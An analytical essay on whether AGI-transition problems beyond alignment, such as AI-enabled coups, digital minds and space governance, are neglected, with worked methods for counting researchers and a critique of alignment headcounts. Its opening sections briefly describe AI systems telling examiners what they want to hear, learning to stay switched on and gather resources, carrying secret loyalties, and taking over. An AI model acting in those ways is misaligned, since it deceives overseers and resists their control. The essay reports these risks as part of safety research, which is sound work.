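# How neglected are the problems of the AGI transition other than alignment? Counting the money and the researchers

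## The claim that problems other than alignment are neglected

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do almost any cognitive task about as well as a skilled human. Several companies are trying to build it. The AGI transition is the period in which such AI arrives and society changes in response. Most people who worry about this period have worried mainly that the systems will not do what their makers want. Technical alignment research tries to prevent this by making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend and keeping them under human control. It is part of a wider field, AI safety, which also includes protection against misuse, and governance and advocacy on AI risk.

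Alignment is hard because developers train modern AI systems, adjusting trillions of numerical parameters whenever the output looks good, rather than writing their behaviour line by line. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* explains that an honest system and one that tells its examiners what they like to hear can earn the same reward. (80,000 Hours is a non-profit that advises people on doing good through their careers, and the text is a chapter of its 2026 career guide.) A system that pursues long-term goals may also learn that staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any goal. The most extreme form of this worry is AI takeover, in which AI systems permanently take control from humanity.

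### What a solved alignment problem would leave open

If alignment research succeeds, engineers could train an army of drones and robots to carry out a head of state's orders exactly as intended, with no hidden aims of their own. If the head of state ordered the army to arrest the parliament, it would do so.

With human soldiers, that order might fail. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, point out that even dictators today rely on other people, since force needs soldiers and government needs civil servants. Those people can refuse, but that obstacle disappears if perfectly aligned, obedient machines do their work. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes a covert version, in which a company's leaders build AI systems that seem to serve a government but are secretly loyal to the leaders and pass that loyalty on to their successors. *Misalignment or misuse?*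 (2025) presents a dilemma in which a misaligned AGI might dominate humanity, while an AGI under human control would give its controllers more power than anyone can plausibly be trusted with.

Other problems can arise without anyone intending harm. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) warns that even a successfully aligned system can do harm through its interactions with other systems and institutions. One example is gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI takes over economic, political and cultural roles. 80,000 Hours compares this to the situation of citizens in oil states. Governments funded by oil revenue typically treat their people worse than governments funded by income tax, because they do not need the people's work, and a government funded by the output of AI would need it even less.

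Another problem is the treatment of digital minds, AI systems that may have experiences or interests that matter morally. Successful alignment could make their position worse, since a developer able to shape an AI's preferences at will could train it to prefer servitude. All of these are "other transition problems", meaning problems the AGI transition raises that solving technical alignment would not by itself settle.

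### The claim as its authors put it

The fullest statement of this claim is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). William MacAskill, a philosopher, co-founded 80,000 Hours and later set up Forethought, the Oxford research group that published the paper in March 2025. On the paper's estimates, AI's research effort grows about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. AI's effort grows this fast because running a model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper each year and the stock of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold. If those trends hold until AI contributes as much to research as humans do, a century of technological progress could fit into a decade. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Human deliberation and institutions would not speed up to match.

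A decade like that would force many decisions that are hard to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important of these "grand challenges" and sort them under ten headings.

| Grand challenge | What it involves |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | Misaligned AI systems seize control from humans |
| Highly destructive technologies | Engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones, much larger nuclear arsenals |
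| Power-concentrating mechanisms | Automated armies and bureaucracies, coups, extreme concentration of wealth |
| Value lock-in mechanisms | Surveillance, permanently loyal AI or unbreakable commitments that fix one group's values for a very long time |
| AI agents and digital minds | Liability for what AI agents do; welfare and legal rights for AI systems |
| Space governance | Who may take resources in the Solar System, and who may settle other stars |
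| New competitive pressures | Races that favour the reckless, blackmail, the gradual handover of human roles to AI |
| Epistemic disruption | Damage to people's ability to find out what is true and to reason together, for instance through mass persuasion by AI |
| Abundance | Whether huge gains in wealth reach most people |
| Unknown unknowns | Technologies and ideas that nobody has yet foreseen |

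Besides the transition problems other than alignment, the list includes AI takeover, which technical alignment is meant to prevent, and engineered pandemics, which have their own field.

One objection is that aligned superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could deal with the other nine problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems, such as nanotechnology, which they think will probably come late enough that preparing now has limited value. They reject it for others, mainly because of timing. A human power grab may come before superintelligence, because an AI with willing human helpers who already hold some power has an easier task than an AI acting alone. If the grab succeeds, the people who carried it out will control the superintelligence. Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. The United States and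 China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, but whichever builds it first loses its reason to share. This seems a good argument for starting early on concentration of power. It is weaker for problems that could wait until better advice is available, and the paper itself sorts the challenges by whether they can wait.

The paper says much less about neglect. It concludes that the broader sweep of challenges "looks alarmingly neglected", but supports this only with passing remarks, for example that almost nobody has tried to think through legal protections for digital people, or that space governance gets little attention from the world at large. It gives no headcount or budget. It also calls AI takeover more neglected than it should be, so it is not arguing that alignment has too many people. A footnote grants that the field of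 AI governance has never concerned itself only with misalignment, which means that some work on the other challenges is already part of AI safety.

In October 2025 MacAskill turned the argument into advice for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out by evidence and reasoning how to do the most good. The movement's usual menu of causes had five entries: global health and development, factory farming, AI safety, biological risk, and "meta" work on the movement itself. MacAskill proposed a menu with eleven more:

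- the character that developers should give AI systems
- the welfare of digital minds
- which rights AIs should have, both in the economy and in politics
- epistemic disruption, including persuasion by AI
- AI tools that help people to reason, decide and cooperate better
- coups by people who use AI
- the preservation of democracy
- gradual disempowerment
- space governance
- s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale
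- macrostrategy, the study of how the large priorities fit together

He mainly claimed that people who go into these areas are generally more valuable there than additional people in technical safety or safety-related governance. He wanted perhaps 15% of the movement's people to work mainly outside the classic causes, rising to 30% or more. His evidence was about recruitment. Fellowships such as MATS, a research training programme, bring a steady supply of people into AI safety, and some employers offer technical safety researchers starting packages of around $1 million a year including equity, while many of the new areas have almost no recruitment pipeline. This gives a reason to expect the gap between the fields to persist, but doesn't show how large it is.

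80,000 Hours says in its 2026 guide that probably around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, while the number is in the tens for each of many other risks. One of these is AI-enabled power concentration, in which a small group uses advanced AI to gain great and unchecked power over everyone else. 80,000 Hours also says that only a handful of people work on how to treat digital minds.

The figure of 1,000 comes from a September 2025 analysis by Stephen McAleese, which found roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff, so nearly half of the people counted do no technical research. The "tens" have weaker support. In the online text, the note for the power concentration figure leads to a table of historical economic data, evidently by mistake. In its separate profile of that problem, 80,000 Hours says it knows of a few dozen people working on it at a handful of organisations,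 fewer of them full time, and adds that a great many people in government, law, universities and civil society work on concentrated power in general.

The three texts are not independent of one another. MacAskill wrote or co-wrote two of them and co-founded the organisation behind the third, which borrows the term "grand challenge" from the March paper. Their agreement should therefore carry less weight than agreement among unconnected sources would.

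Some people who fear AGI reject this ordering. According to 80,000 Hours, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that alignment is basically impossible with current methods and that the only answer is to stop building such systems. Anyone who thinks takeover is nearly certain has little reason to work on the society that comes afterwards. Yet even *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a long halt motivated mainly by misalignment, lists power concentration, misuse and mass unemployment as problems that a quick solution to alignment would not solve.

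MacAskill answers the objection with an example. In it, AI takeover has a 90% chance of happening and would destroy all the value of the future, while the other problems would halve the value of any future without a takeover. The expected value of the future is then 5% of what it could be. Eliminating the takeover risk would raise it to 50%. Halving both the takeover risk and the loss from the other problems would raise it to 41%, and MacAskill thinks that halving both is probably easier than eliminating one.

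The same numbers give less support to work on the other problems when the two halvings are considered separately, which MacAskill did not do. Halving the takeover risk alone raises the expected value from 5% to 27.5%, a gain of 22.5 points. Halving the other losses alone raises it to 7.5%, a gain of 2.5 points. Someone who accepts the 90% takeover risk should therefore start with the other problems only if halving those losses takes less than a ninth of the effort of halving the takeover risk. That could be true if hardly anyone has tried. The more likely someone thinks takeover is, the more the case for working on the other problems depends on how neglected they are.

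### How to test the claim by counting

Neglectedness is how few resources a problem receives, usually measured in people or money per year. 80,000 Hours multiplies it by the problem's scale and solvability to judge how pressing the problem is. Neglectedness matters because the first people in a field can take the easiest and most valuable tasks, which leaves less for those who come later. Neglectedness alone is weak evidence that a problem is pressing, because hardly anyone works on unimportant problems either.

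The people working on a problem are usually counted in full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one person working full time, or several part-timers whose hours add up to that. Counting FTE rather than people makes a large difference in small fields. Thirty people who each spend one day a week on a problem amount to six FTE.

Testing the claim takes five steps.

1. Decide what counts. Focused work is aimed at a problem in the form that advanced AI would give it; adjacent work belongs to an established field that bears on the problem without having been aimed at it. Pandemic prevention shows how much can turn on such a choice. According to 80,000 Hours, the world spent around $130 billion in 2024 on preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks, but a biosecurity expert who weighted the spending by its relevance to catastrophic pandemics arrived at $1–10 billion, and the measures that look most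 effective against the worst cases probably receive less than $100 million. The largest of these figures is more than a thousand times the smallest.

2. Count the people and the money on each side.

3. Set the counts together, with the same rules for both. A total for AI safety that includes managers and policy staff will exaggerate the gap if the total for digital minds includes only researchers.

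4. Convert the gap into marginal value, which is the good done by one more person or dollar, given what is already being spent. A field with thirty times fewer people does not automatically offer thirty times more to the next recruit. The answer depends on how fast returns fall as a field grows, and a common assumption is logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of resources achieves the same amount of progress.

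5. Check absorptive capacity, meaning how many more people or dollars the field can use well at present. MacAskill himself thinks the new areas have much less of it than AI safety does, and expects most of the people who take an interest in them to pursue other careers for now.

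## Deciding which work to count, with space governance as the example

Space governance means making rules for what countries and companies do in space. Estimates of how many people work on it range from about one to about 500, and nearly all of the difference comes from which work is counted.

Both ends of the range come from 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* profile (Moorhouse, 2022), which estimates that 400–500 people work directly on the subject. It estimates that fewer than five research it from a longtermist perspective, with the very long-run future as their main concern, and that together they may amount to no more than one full-time equivalent. The larger figure includes academics, corporate staff who plan for the long term, and people at national and international space agencies that deal with governance. 80,000 Hours doesn't publish the list behind that figure or date either headcount,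 and the profile mixes text from 2022 with satellite figures from mid-2025.

A newer count covers only people working on space governance from a longtermist perspective. In November 2025, Birnbaum asked for someone to list the people in very neglected fields, because newcomers choose these fields for being neglected, often without a real headcount to go on (*Noah Birnbaum's Quick takes*, 2025). Jordan Stone, whom Forethought lists as a visiting scholar, replied the next month that such lists already existed for space governance and tended to name 10–15 people, who together did the work of about three full-time people. Stone was "like 90% sure" of knowing them all.

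Stone doesn't share the names without permission, so outsiders can't check the lists. Still, a field of 15 is small enough for one person to know, and Stone says that little of its work is undercover. Undercover work is a real obstacle to counting in insect welfare. The midpoint of the broad estimate, 450 people, is 150 times Stone's three FTE.

### What the focused work studies

Focused work on space governance mostly asks who may claim resources inside the Solar System and who may send missions beyond it.

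Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so if AI and robots can build factories in space, industry there could outgrow everything on Earth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that whoever got there first could turn a short technological lead into lasting dominance without attacking anyone. It cites the precedent of Russia, which expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons, and is still powerful largely because of that land. International law could help even without a world police force, because other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could if a grab for resources were clearly illegal.

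A small probe could carry the instructions and machinery for starting a settlement around another star, so the mission would not need living passengers. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the minimum energy needed to send a one-kilogram probe to each of the ten billion galaxies within reach, at 99% of the speed of light, is less than the Sun puts out in a minute. They think a settled star system would be easier to defend than to attack, so the first arrivals could keep it indefinitely.

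Some recent work concerns space closer to Earth. In a podcast episode announced in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter in November 2026, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, whether the United States could then keep its rivals out of space, and how those rivals might fight back by jamming, hacking or striking launch sites.

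Ordinary space law already bears on these questions. The Outer Space Treaty, in force since 1967, forbids the "national appropriation" of outer space, including celestial bodies. It doesn't define the term or settle whether a company may take resources from the Moon or an asteroid. The Moon Agreement of 1979 called such resources the "common heritage of mankind", but no major spacefaring nation ratified it. The United States, Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have since passed their own laws to attract or protect space mining companies. More than 40 countries have also signed the Artemis Accords, an American framework for space exploration that was set up outside the United Nations.

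A lawyer may spend a year working out what "national appropriation" means in the Outer Space Treaty for a mining client and never think about AGI. Yet the answer would apply to a fleet of self-replicating mining robots as well as to a single probe mining an asteroid. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* proposes work on the same treaty, to influence how countries understand it before anyone makes a de facto grab for resources.

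### Topic, motive or expected effect

The count of 400–500 people goes by topic, so it includes anyone whose job concerns the rules of space, even if they work on debris or anti-satellite weapons. This rule is easy to apply because job titles and publications show the topic, but it includes much work that would matter little to the AGI transition. Applied carelessly to money, it would greatly overstate spending on space governance. 80,000 Hours puts government space budgets at around $70 billion and the private space industry at just over $300 billion, but most of this pays for hardware and services, and very little pays for thinking about rules.

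The narrow counts include people who do the work for the sake of the long-run future, which is not quite the same as counting focused work. A longtermist may study arms control in orbit because the loss of early-warning satellites could set off a war between great powers. The 80,000 Hours profile gives this as a main reason to work on space governance, and it would hold even if nobody ever built AGI. Advanced AI comes up in the profile largely as an objection, because it might arrive first and make early work on space irrelevant. So some of the people in the narrow counts may be doing adjacent work.

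A count by motive also leaves out people who do relevant work for other reasons. *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space* (2026), from Brookings, a long-established Washington think tank, warns that AI will worsen market concentration and cybersecurity problems in the space sector. Brookings' *Space Exploration* topic page lists a June 2026 piece on the governance of orbital data centres, which would run computers on satellites. Stone has put orbital data centres on the agenda of a new longtermist organisation. A count by motive would include Stone's work on them but not the Brookings piece, although the same official could read both.

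Counting by expected effect means weighing work by how much it would change what happens if AGI arrives, regardless of who does it or why. This rule comes closest to what neglectedness is supposed to measure, which is whether somebody has already done the most useful tasks. It is also the hardest rule to apply, because people can't tell a job's effect from its title and have to use their judgment. People in a field that recruits by calling itself neglected have a reason to judge outsiders' work harshly.

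### Organisations, people or projects

The next choice is the unit. Organisations are the easiest to find, and the 80,000 Hours profile lists seven think tanks and legal institutes that work on space policy. But the number of organisations can change while the amount of work stays the same. MATS's *Forethought*, a page for would-be trainees, describes the group as a small research organisation of generalists with six topics of interest, including space governance. *JordanStone's Quick takes* has since announced that Stone and Chase Hamilton, a space lawyer, are leaving to set up a separate organisation for longtermist space governance. That adds one organisation immediately, but no FTE until somebody new joins.

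Lists of organisations also go out of date. In *Announcing the Center for Space Governance*, published soon after the 80,000 Hours profile, the center promised to "define and map the field". The Space Futures Initiative started around the same time with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX later collapsed, and by February 2025, as far as Stone could tell, many of the people involved had moved to AI safety or s-risk work.

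Counting people avoids some of this, but most of the people on Stone's lists work on space only part of the time. Three FTE spread over 10–15 people is 0.2 to 0.3 of a full-time job each. Fin Moorhouse, the person most newcomers contact, is a good example. Forethought's *Fin Moorhouse* page lists five articles published between March 2025 and January 2026. Only one, on space debris and the blocking of launches, is specifically about space, and another, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, has a few paragraphs on the subject. A headcount would count him as one person, while a count of projects would count him as a little over a fifth of one. Neither method measures the hours he spends on space, which only Moorhouse could supply.

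Budgets are even harder to estimate, because nobody seems to have published one for focused work on space governance. The nearest figure comes from Forethought's *Research on how to navigate the transition*, a funding appeal from about late 2025, which reports $5.2 million raised in twelve months for all of the group's work. The appeal lists five likely research topics for 2026, including space governance, where the plan is only to scope out what could be done. An even split would give space governance about $1 million, but there is no evidence that the split is even, and the amount raised may differ from the amount spent. A budget of $1 million would also come to more than $300,000 for each of Stone's three FTE, which seems high for research of this kind, so the true figure for 2025 was probably lower.

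Spending and staff may both have grown since. Forethought has run a six-month research sprint on space governance, and the new organisation is looking for people. But the newsletter that announced the podcast says that Parrack "was" a researcher at Forethought, which may mean Parrack has left. Stone's headcount of three FTE may now be too low, but no newer one seems to be public.

### Government and company staff

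There is a good case for including civil servants and company staff, as the broad count does, because they make the decisions. SpaceX, for example, has to bring down its Starlink satellites at the end of their lives as a condition of its licence from the American communications regulator. If the count left out such regulators, it would look as if only a few essayists worked on space governance.

But many of these people work on space for only part of the week. 80,000 Hours warns would-be diplomats that even those who succeed in influencing space law will probably spend much of their time on unrelated matters. Others may make the problem worse. A company lawyer whose job is to win early recognition for mining claims works on the topic full time, but may make a race for resources more likely. In a headcount, this lawyer and an official trying to prevent the race both count as people working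 on the problem.

Whichever way the choice goes, it has to be the same for alignment, where AI companies employ many of the researchers.

### Weighting adjacent work

Counting adjacent workers in full makes a problem look crowded, and leaving them out makes it look deserted. The obvious compromise is to count each of them as a fraction, w, of a focused worker:

**effective count = focused FTE + w × adjacent FTE**

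If Stone's three FTE are the focused work and 450 people do adjacent work, giving adjacent work a weight w of 0.1 makes the effective count 3 + 0.1 × 450 = 48, sixteen times the narrow count. This treats all 450 as full-time, which is generous. The effective count is a worked example, not a published estimate.

| Weight w | Effective count (FTE) | Multiple of the narrow count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
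| 0.01 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 48 | 16 |
| 1 | 453 | 151 |

The adjacent field contributes as much focused work as the focused one when w reaches 1/150, which is a day and a half a year for someone who works 220 days. Relying on the narrow count alone therefore means assuming that the average space lawyer, official or strategist does well under a day and a half of focused work a year. That is easy to believe of people who track debris, but much less plausible for people who work on property rights.

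The value of w depends on two judgements: what share of their time adjacent specialists spend on questions that would still matter after AGI, and how useful an hour of that work is compared with an hour of focused work. If they spend 20% of their time on these questions and each hour is half as useful, w is 0.1. If they spend 5% and each hour is a tenth as useful, w is 0.005 and the effective count is just over five. Both pairs of guesses are defensible, yet the resulting values of w differ by a factor of 20.

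Researchers could at least estimate the share of time by sampling what the adjacent field publishes and sorting it by relevance. Four recent pieces on the Brookings page cover the US Space Force, investment in space infrastructure, the legal duty to act with "due regard" for others in space, and orbital data centres. Judging by the titles, the last two bear on how rivals would have to treat each other during a rush into space, and the first two are less relevant. Four titles from one think tank are weak evidence of how 450 people spend their time, but a few hundred papers would give a usable estimate.

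Usefulness is harder to judge. One approach is to imagine that the focused researchers all stopped tomorrow and ask how much of their agenda the adjacent field would still cover before AGI arrived. The founders of the new organisation apparently think it would cover little. Part of their plan is to influence the existing field of space policy so that it deals better with long-term issues, which makes sense only if it deals with them poorly now and could improve. The weight given to one person's work can also change quickly. According to Forethought's *Chase Hamilton* page, Hamilton used to advise technology companies on space law and export controls at a global law firm, and now works on space governance under rapid, AI-driven growth. That career change took Hamilton from adjacent to focused work that uses largely the same skills.

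The weight also depends on how much of today's law would survive AGI. 80,000 Hours worries that later decisions will erase the effects of early efforts, and that the arrival of very powerful AI makes this especially likely. If so, the work of ordinary space lawyers should get a weight near zero, though much of the focused work would be wasted too. Stone, by contrast, expects AI-assisted institutions to inherit whatever coordination arrangements exist when AGI arrives, and early control of launch capacity, asteroids and the Moon's poles to be hard to undo. Stone reasonably takes this as a reason to work on space governance now. But it makes the problem less neglected as well as bigger, because the inherited arrangements will mostly come from ordinary space law, which should therefore count for more.

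A single weight for everyone is crude. If 50 of the 450 work on resource rights and deserve a weight of 0.5, while the other 400 deserve 0.01, the adjacent field adds 25 + 4 = 29 FTE, for a total of 32. A ninth of the people then account for 25 of the 29 FTE added, so better information about those 50 would improve the estimate more than a better count of the whole field.

Weighted totals can also hide growth. Focused work grew from perhaps one FTE in the 80,000 Hours estimate to about three in Stone's. With w at 0.1 and the adjacent field unchanged, the effective count only rises from 46 to 48, so readers can learn almost nothing from it about whether the focused field is growing quickly. Publishing the focused and adjacent counts separately, alongside the weight, is safer because readers can then use a different weight.

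### Work that serves two problems

Some work addresses two problems at once, which makes it difficult to categorize. AI developers write model specifications, documents that set out how their systems should behave. Suppose a team writes one that requires the system to refuse to help with a coup, then trains and tests the system until it complies. Deciding what the system should refuse is work on power concentration, and getting it to refuse reliably is alignment work. Forethought's plans for 2026 include several such projects, including research on what specifications should say and technical methods for finding secret loyalties in AI systems. Space governance also overlaps with power concentration, because a company's seizure of the Solar System's resources would be an extreme case of it.

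Such work can be counted in full under both problems, split between them, or assigned to the one it is mainly meant to address. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 FTE work only on alignment, 10 only on power concentration, and another 10 on specifications of this kind.

| Rule | Alignment | Power concentration | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count in full for both | 110 | 20 | 5.5 to 1 |
| Split evenly | 105 | 15 | 7 to 1 |
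| Main purpose: alignment | 110 | 10 | 11 to 1 |
| Main purpose: power concentration | 100 | 20 | 5 to 1 |

The ratio more than doubles from the lowest row to the highest, although everyone in the example does the same work in every row. The ten people barely change the total for alignment, but they can double the total for power concentration.

Counting shared work in full toward both problems works well for measuring how much help each one gets. A specification that prevents a coup is no less effective at that because it also helps with alignment. But this method counts some people twice, so the table's first row shows 130 workers when there are only 120. Anyone adding up a whole field or dividing a budget has to split the shared work between the problems. An even split is arbitrary, and a better one requires asking the workers how they spend their time.

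Assigning work by its main purpose requires the least information, which is probably why it appeals to people. It also tends to favour the larger field. A researcher on an AI company's alignment team will probably be counted as an alignment researcher, whatever the project, which makes the smaller problem look more neglected than it is. When the claim is that small problems are neglected, it makes sense to divide shared work between the problems for the main estimate, then check whether the claim still holds when the small problem gets full credit for that work.

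### Whether space governance is a problem or a skill

All of these rules assume that space governance is a problem in its own right. Stone (2025) argues in *Space Governance is not a cause area* that it isn't. In the effective altruism movement, a "cause area" is a problem that people can compare with others and rank. Stone wrote the piece for a week when the movement's forum invites unfinished drafts, and warned that its conclusions contradict one another, but the central argument is clear enough.

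Some groups solve a problem that exists now, such as disease in poor countries. Others try to prevent a future one, such as an engineered pandemic. Still others help everyone else work better, for example by building the effective altruism movement. Stone thinks that space governance mainly supports other causes, though it is usually classed as preventing a future problem. Great powers may fight in space, its size would allow suffering on an enormous scale, and satellites help to monitor the climate. On this view, expertise in space policy resembles expertise in international policy, which a person can apply to pandemics or to AI. Scale, neglectedness and solvability are properties of problems, not of supporting skills such as graphic design.

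If Stone is right, a table of neglected problems shouldn't have a row for space governance. The three FTE would instead be counted under war prevention, power concentration and s-risks, depending on what each person's work was for.

In the replies, David T, who expected to have a say in research grants that might touch on space governance, went further than Stone and called it mostly a background consideration for other work. David T also denied that neglect was the main difficulty, arguing that everyone in the field already knows anti-satellite weapons are a terrible idea, but countries have tested them anyway because nobody can enforce rules or make countries coordinate. More researchers would not change that. This is a serious objection to reading much into low headcounts, though it applies better to weapons and debris, which experts have studied for decades, than to claims on other star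 systems. David Manheim broadly shared David T's view but strongly disagreed with the conclusion, arguing that even if space governance is not the best single cause, a small share of the movement's effort there could be hugely valuable in many possible futures.

Stone replied to David T that space also has problems of its own. China, Russia and the United States disagree about how to claim sites for a base at the Moon's south pole. Mining companies might accidentally shift the orbits of asteroids. Debris could build up around the Moon, where satellites can't burn up in an atmosphere as they do above Earth. These examples answer the objection that space governance is only a skill. But none of them depends on AGI, so they are a stronger reason to add a row for ordinary space policy than to list space governance among the problems that the AGI transition raises.

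In a later discussion Stone offered a defence that does involve AGI. Many of the worst outcomes, such as a power grab through space industry or swarms of autonomous weapons in orbit, need both advanced AI and activity in space. That is true, but a count of work on power concentration could include work on power grabs through space industry. Stone also doubts that space adds much to this risk, because growth on Earth alone might give one country a decisive advantage before it builds much in orbit.

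If all the other problems were solved, so that nobody seized power, no great powers went to war, and AI systems were aligned and well treated, somebody would still have to decide who may settle other stars and on what terms. No other heading covers that decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it matters enormously, while Stone, who says this may be a minority view, thinks races to other star systems don't matter very much. The case for giving space governance a separate row depends largely on who is right.

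In practice the row can stay, provided that work on grabbing resources within the Solar System follows the rule for work with two purposes. That may leave very little in the row. The agenda of Stone's new organisation includes orbital data centres, military activity beyond Earth orbit and the use of AI in space surveillance, all of which are within the Solar System. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the three FTE goes to settlement beyond the Solar System, and it could easily be less than one FTE.

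## Counting the people in technical alignment

80,000 Hours' figure of about 1,000 people is based on two lists of organisations in McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). One covers technical AI safety, and the other covers non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy.

### How McAleese counted

McAleese searched for organisations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and reports on the results. McAleese then checked each organisation's team page, its staff on LinkedIn and the names on its published work, and made what the post calls "an intuitive guess" at its number of FTE.

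The first version listed 70 technical organisations with 645 FTE, of which 620 were at organisations still active in 2025. It also listed 45 non-technical organisations with 489 FTE. A reader then noticed that Apart Research appeared twice, once with 10 FTE and once with 40. McAleese replaced the two entries with a single one of 30, which brought the technical total down to 629, or 604 at active organisations. A later version of the post lists 49 non-technical organisations with 500 FTE.

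More than half of the active technical organisations have five FTE or fewer. The five largest (the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the evaluation group METR, Apart Research and Google DeepMind) have 181 between them, 30% of the total. A mistake about a large company could therefore change the total much more than a mistake about a small academic group.

McAleese also fitted growth curves, which show technical FTE growing by 21% a year and the non-technical field by roughly 30%. The technical rate is probably too low, because the model assumes each organisation has had its present number of staff since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. One reader recalled at most 30 people worldwide doing this kind of research in 2015, compared with about 50 in the model. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high.

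Another reader pointed out that the AI companies' own research seems to be growing by 30–40% a year. If so, alignment is growing more slowly than the work it is supposed to make safe. 80,000 Hours estimates that probably fewer than 10,000 people research frontier AI.

### Earlier headcounts

In 2022 McAleese counted about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTE. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023), written for 80,000 Hours, also estimated a total of 400, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. The previous 80,000 Hours figure was 300, and Hilton attributed the increase to a better estimate rather than growth in the field.

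The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of Hilton's three methods started from McAleese's list. The other two used AI Watch (a database of people and organisations in the field) and an earlier estimate by Gavin Leech that included a share of academic computer science.

| Hilton's method | Technical safety, FTE (90% interval) | Governance and strategy, FTE (90% interval) |
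|---|---|---|
| AI Watch database | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Leech's estimate, adapted | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese's list, adjusted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

Hilton combined the estimates from the three methods with a geometric mean, which keeps one high estimate from dominating. This gives about 310 technical and 107 governance FTE. The method most focused on including academics yielded two to three times as many technical people as the other two, and that gap is still the largest uncertainty in the newer count.

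Hilton left out people who were still training for the field, and engineers whose systems might be useful for safety research. Hilton estimated support staff at about 770 FTE, but the interval ran from 2 to 2,357, so wide that the number is effectively unknown. Hilton spent about two days on the work and saw little point in spending longer, since a field of 300 and a field of 400 are both tiny. That is fair if the only question is whether alignment needs more people, but comparing alignment with another small field requires more precision.

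### Who is missing and who doesn't belong

A researcher who works on technical safety at a university objected that McAleese had really counted the staff of organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which leaves out many academics who work on safety more or less full time without using the label. McAleese accepted the point and added the example of a language model researcher who splits the week evenly between new alignment methods and ordinary benchmarks and is not counted. The 2025 list also has no row for independent researchers and scattered academics, who made up about 80 people in the 2022 list.

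The same critic suggested looking through Chinese research institutes. The technical list includes only one Chinese group, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTE. That is under 2% of the total, which is implausibly low for a country with so many AI researchers.

Another reader noticed that McAleese always revises the estimates upward. In 2022 McAleese thought that fewer than 50 people had worked on technical safety in 2016, but by 2025 the estimate for 2016 had passed 100. The reader reasoned that if McAleese keeps discovering people who had been in the field for years, the current count is probably 50–100% too low. McAleese replied that the new list does include more organisations, but that part of the rise comes from a cruder growth model, which no longer accounts for organisations starting small. This reply weakens the reader's argument but doesn't refute it.

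Some of the errors are overcounts. The non-technical list gives the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge 25 FTE, but a researcher there said that perhaps a quarter of its work concerns very advanced AI and the rest covers broader questions of ethics and the humanities. McAleese offered to lower the figure. A reader of the 2022 count had similarly said that well under 10 researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington focused on AI safety, but the 2025 list gives it 20. Such overcounts are mostly on the non-technical side, so they affect the total for AI safety much more than the total for alignment.

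### Safety teams inside the companies

McAleese estimates that Anthropic has 40 technical FTE, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. When a reader was surprised by these low numbers, McAleese explained that they cover teams working full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of how AI models work on the inside. McAleese inferred the size of these teams from the companies' research agendas and publications, and acknowledged that many other employees might work on safety some of the time.

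OpenAI's own figure is 13 times McAleese's. Kolter testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that about 200 people at the company work on safety, according to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). That is still only about 4% of the staff, since Palazzolo's *OpenAI* (2026), an organisation chart published by The Information, gives the company roughly 4,500 employees.

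But the 200 do different jobs. Some build guardrails and run evaluations, some work on the company's framework for severe risks, and some carry out investigations. Others write the model specification, which has two purposes and so falls under the rules for shared work. Only one of the teams Kolter named has alignment as its main task, though other teams have apparently taken over some of the research from two groups OpenAI dissolved. Nobody has published a breakdown, so the number of people at OpenAI doing alignment research could be anywhere from McAleese's 15 to well over 100.

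Team names don't help much in counting alignment researchers. OpenAI's mission alignment team had seven members when the company disbanded it in early 2026. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team's job was to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everybody, which isn't technical alignment research. That summer OpenAI moved to embed safety work within its research organisation as Heidecke, its head of safety, was leaving, The Next Web (2026) reported. In August the Financial Times reported that responsibility for several catastrophic risks had gone to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the preparedness team that used to assess those risks, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). An outsider's count by team could change every few months even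 if the same people kept doing the same work.

Departures change the count. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) listed eight people who had left OpenAI's AGI safety research, in addition to Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had co-led its "superalignment" team. Eight is more than half of the 15 people McAleese counts at OpenAI a year later.

The boundary is just as hard to draw at Google DeepMind. In 2024 one of its safety researchers said any figure between 30 and 50 was defensible for its AGI alignment and frontier safety teams, and that they had already grown by 37% that year. McAleese counted 30 in 2025, the bottom of the 2024 range, but a reader of that count thought the team had passed 40. Two more years of growth at 37% would have brought the 2024 range to about 55 to 95 people by mid-2026.

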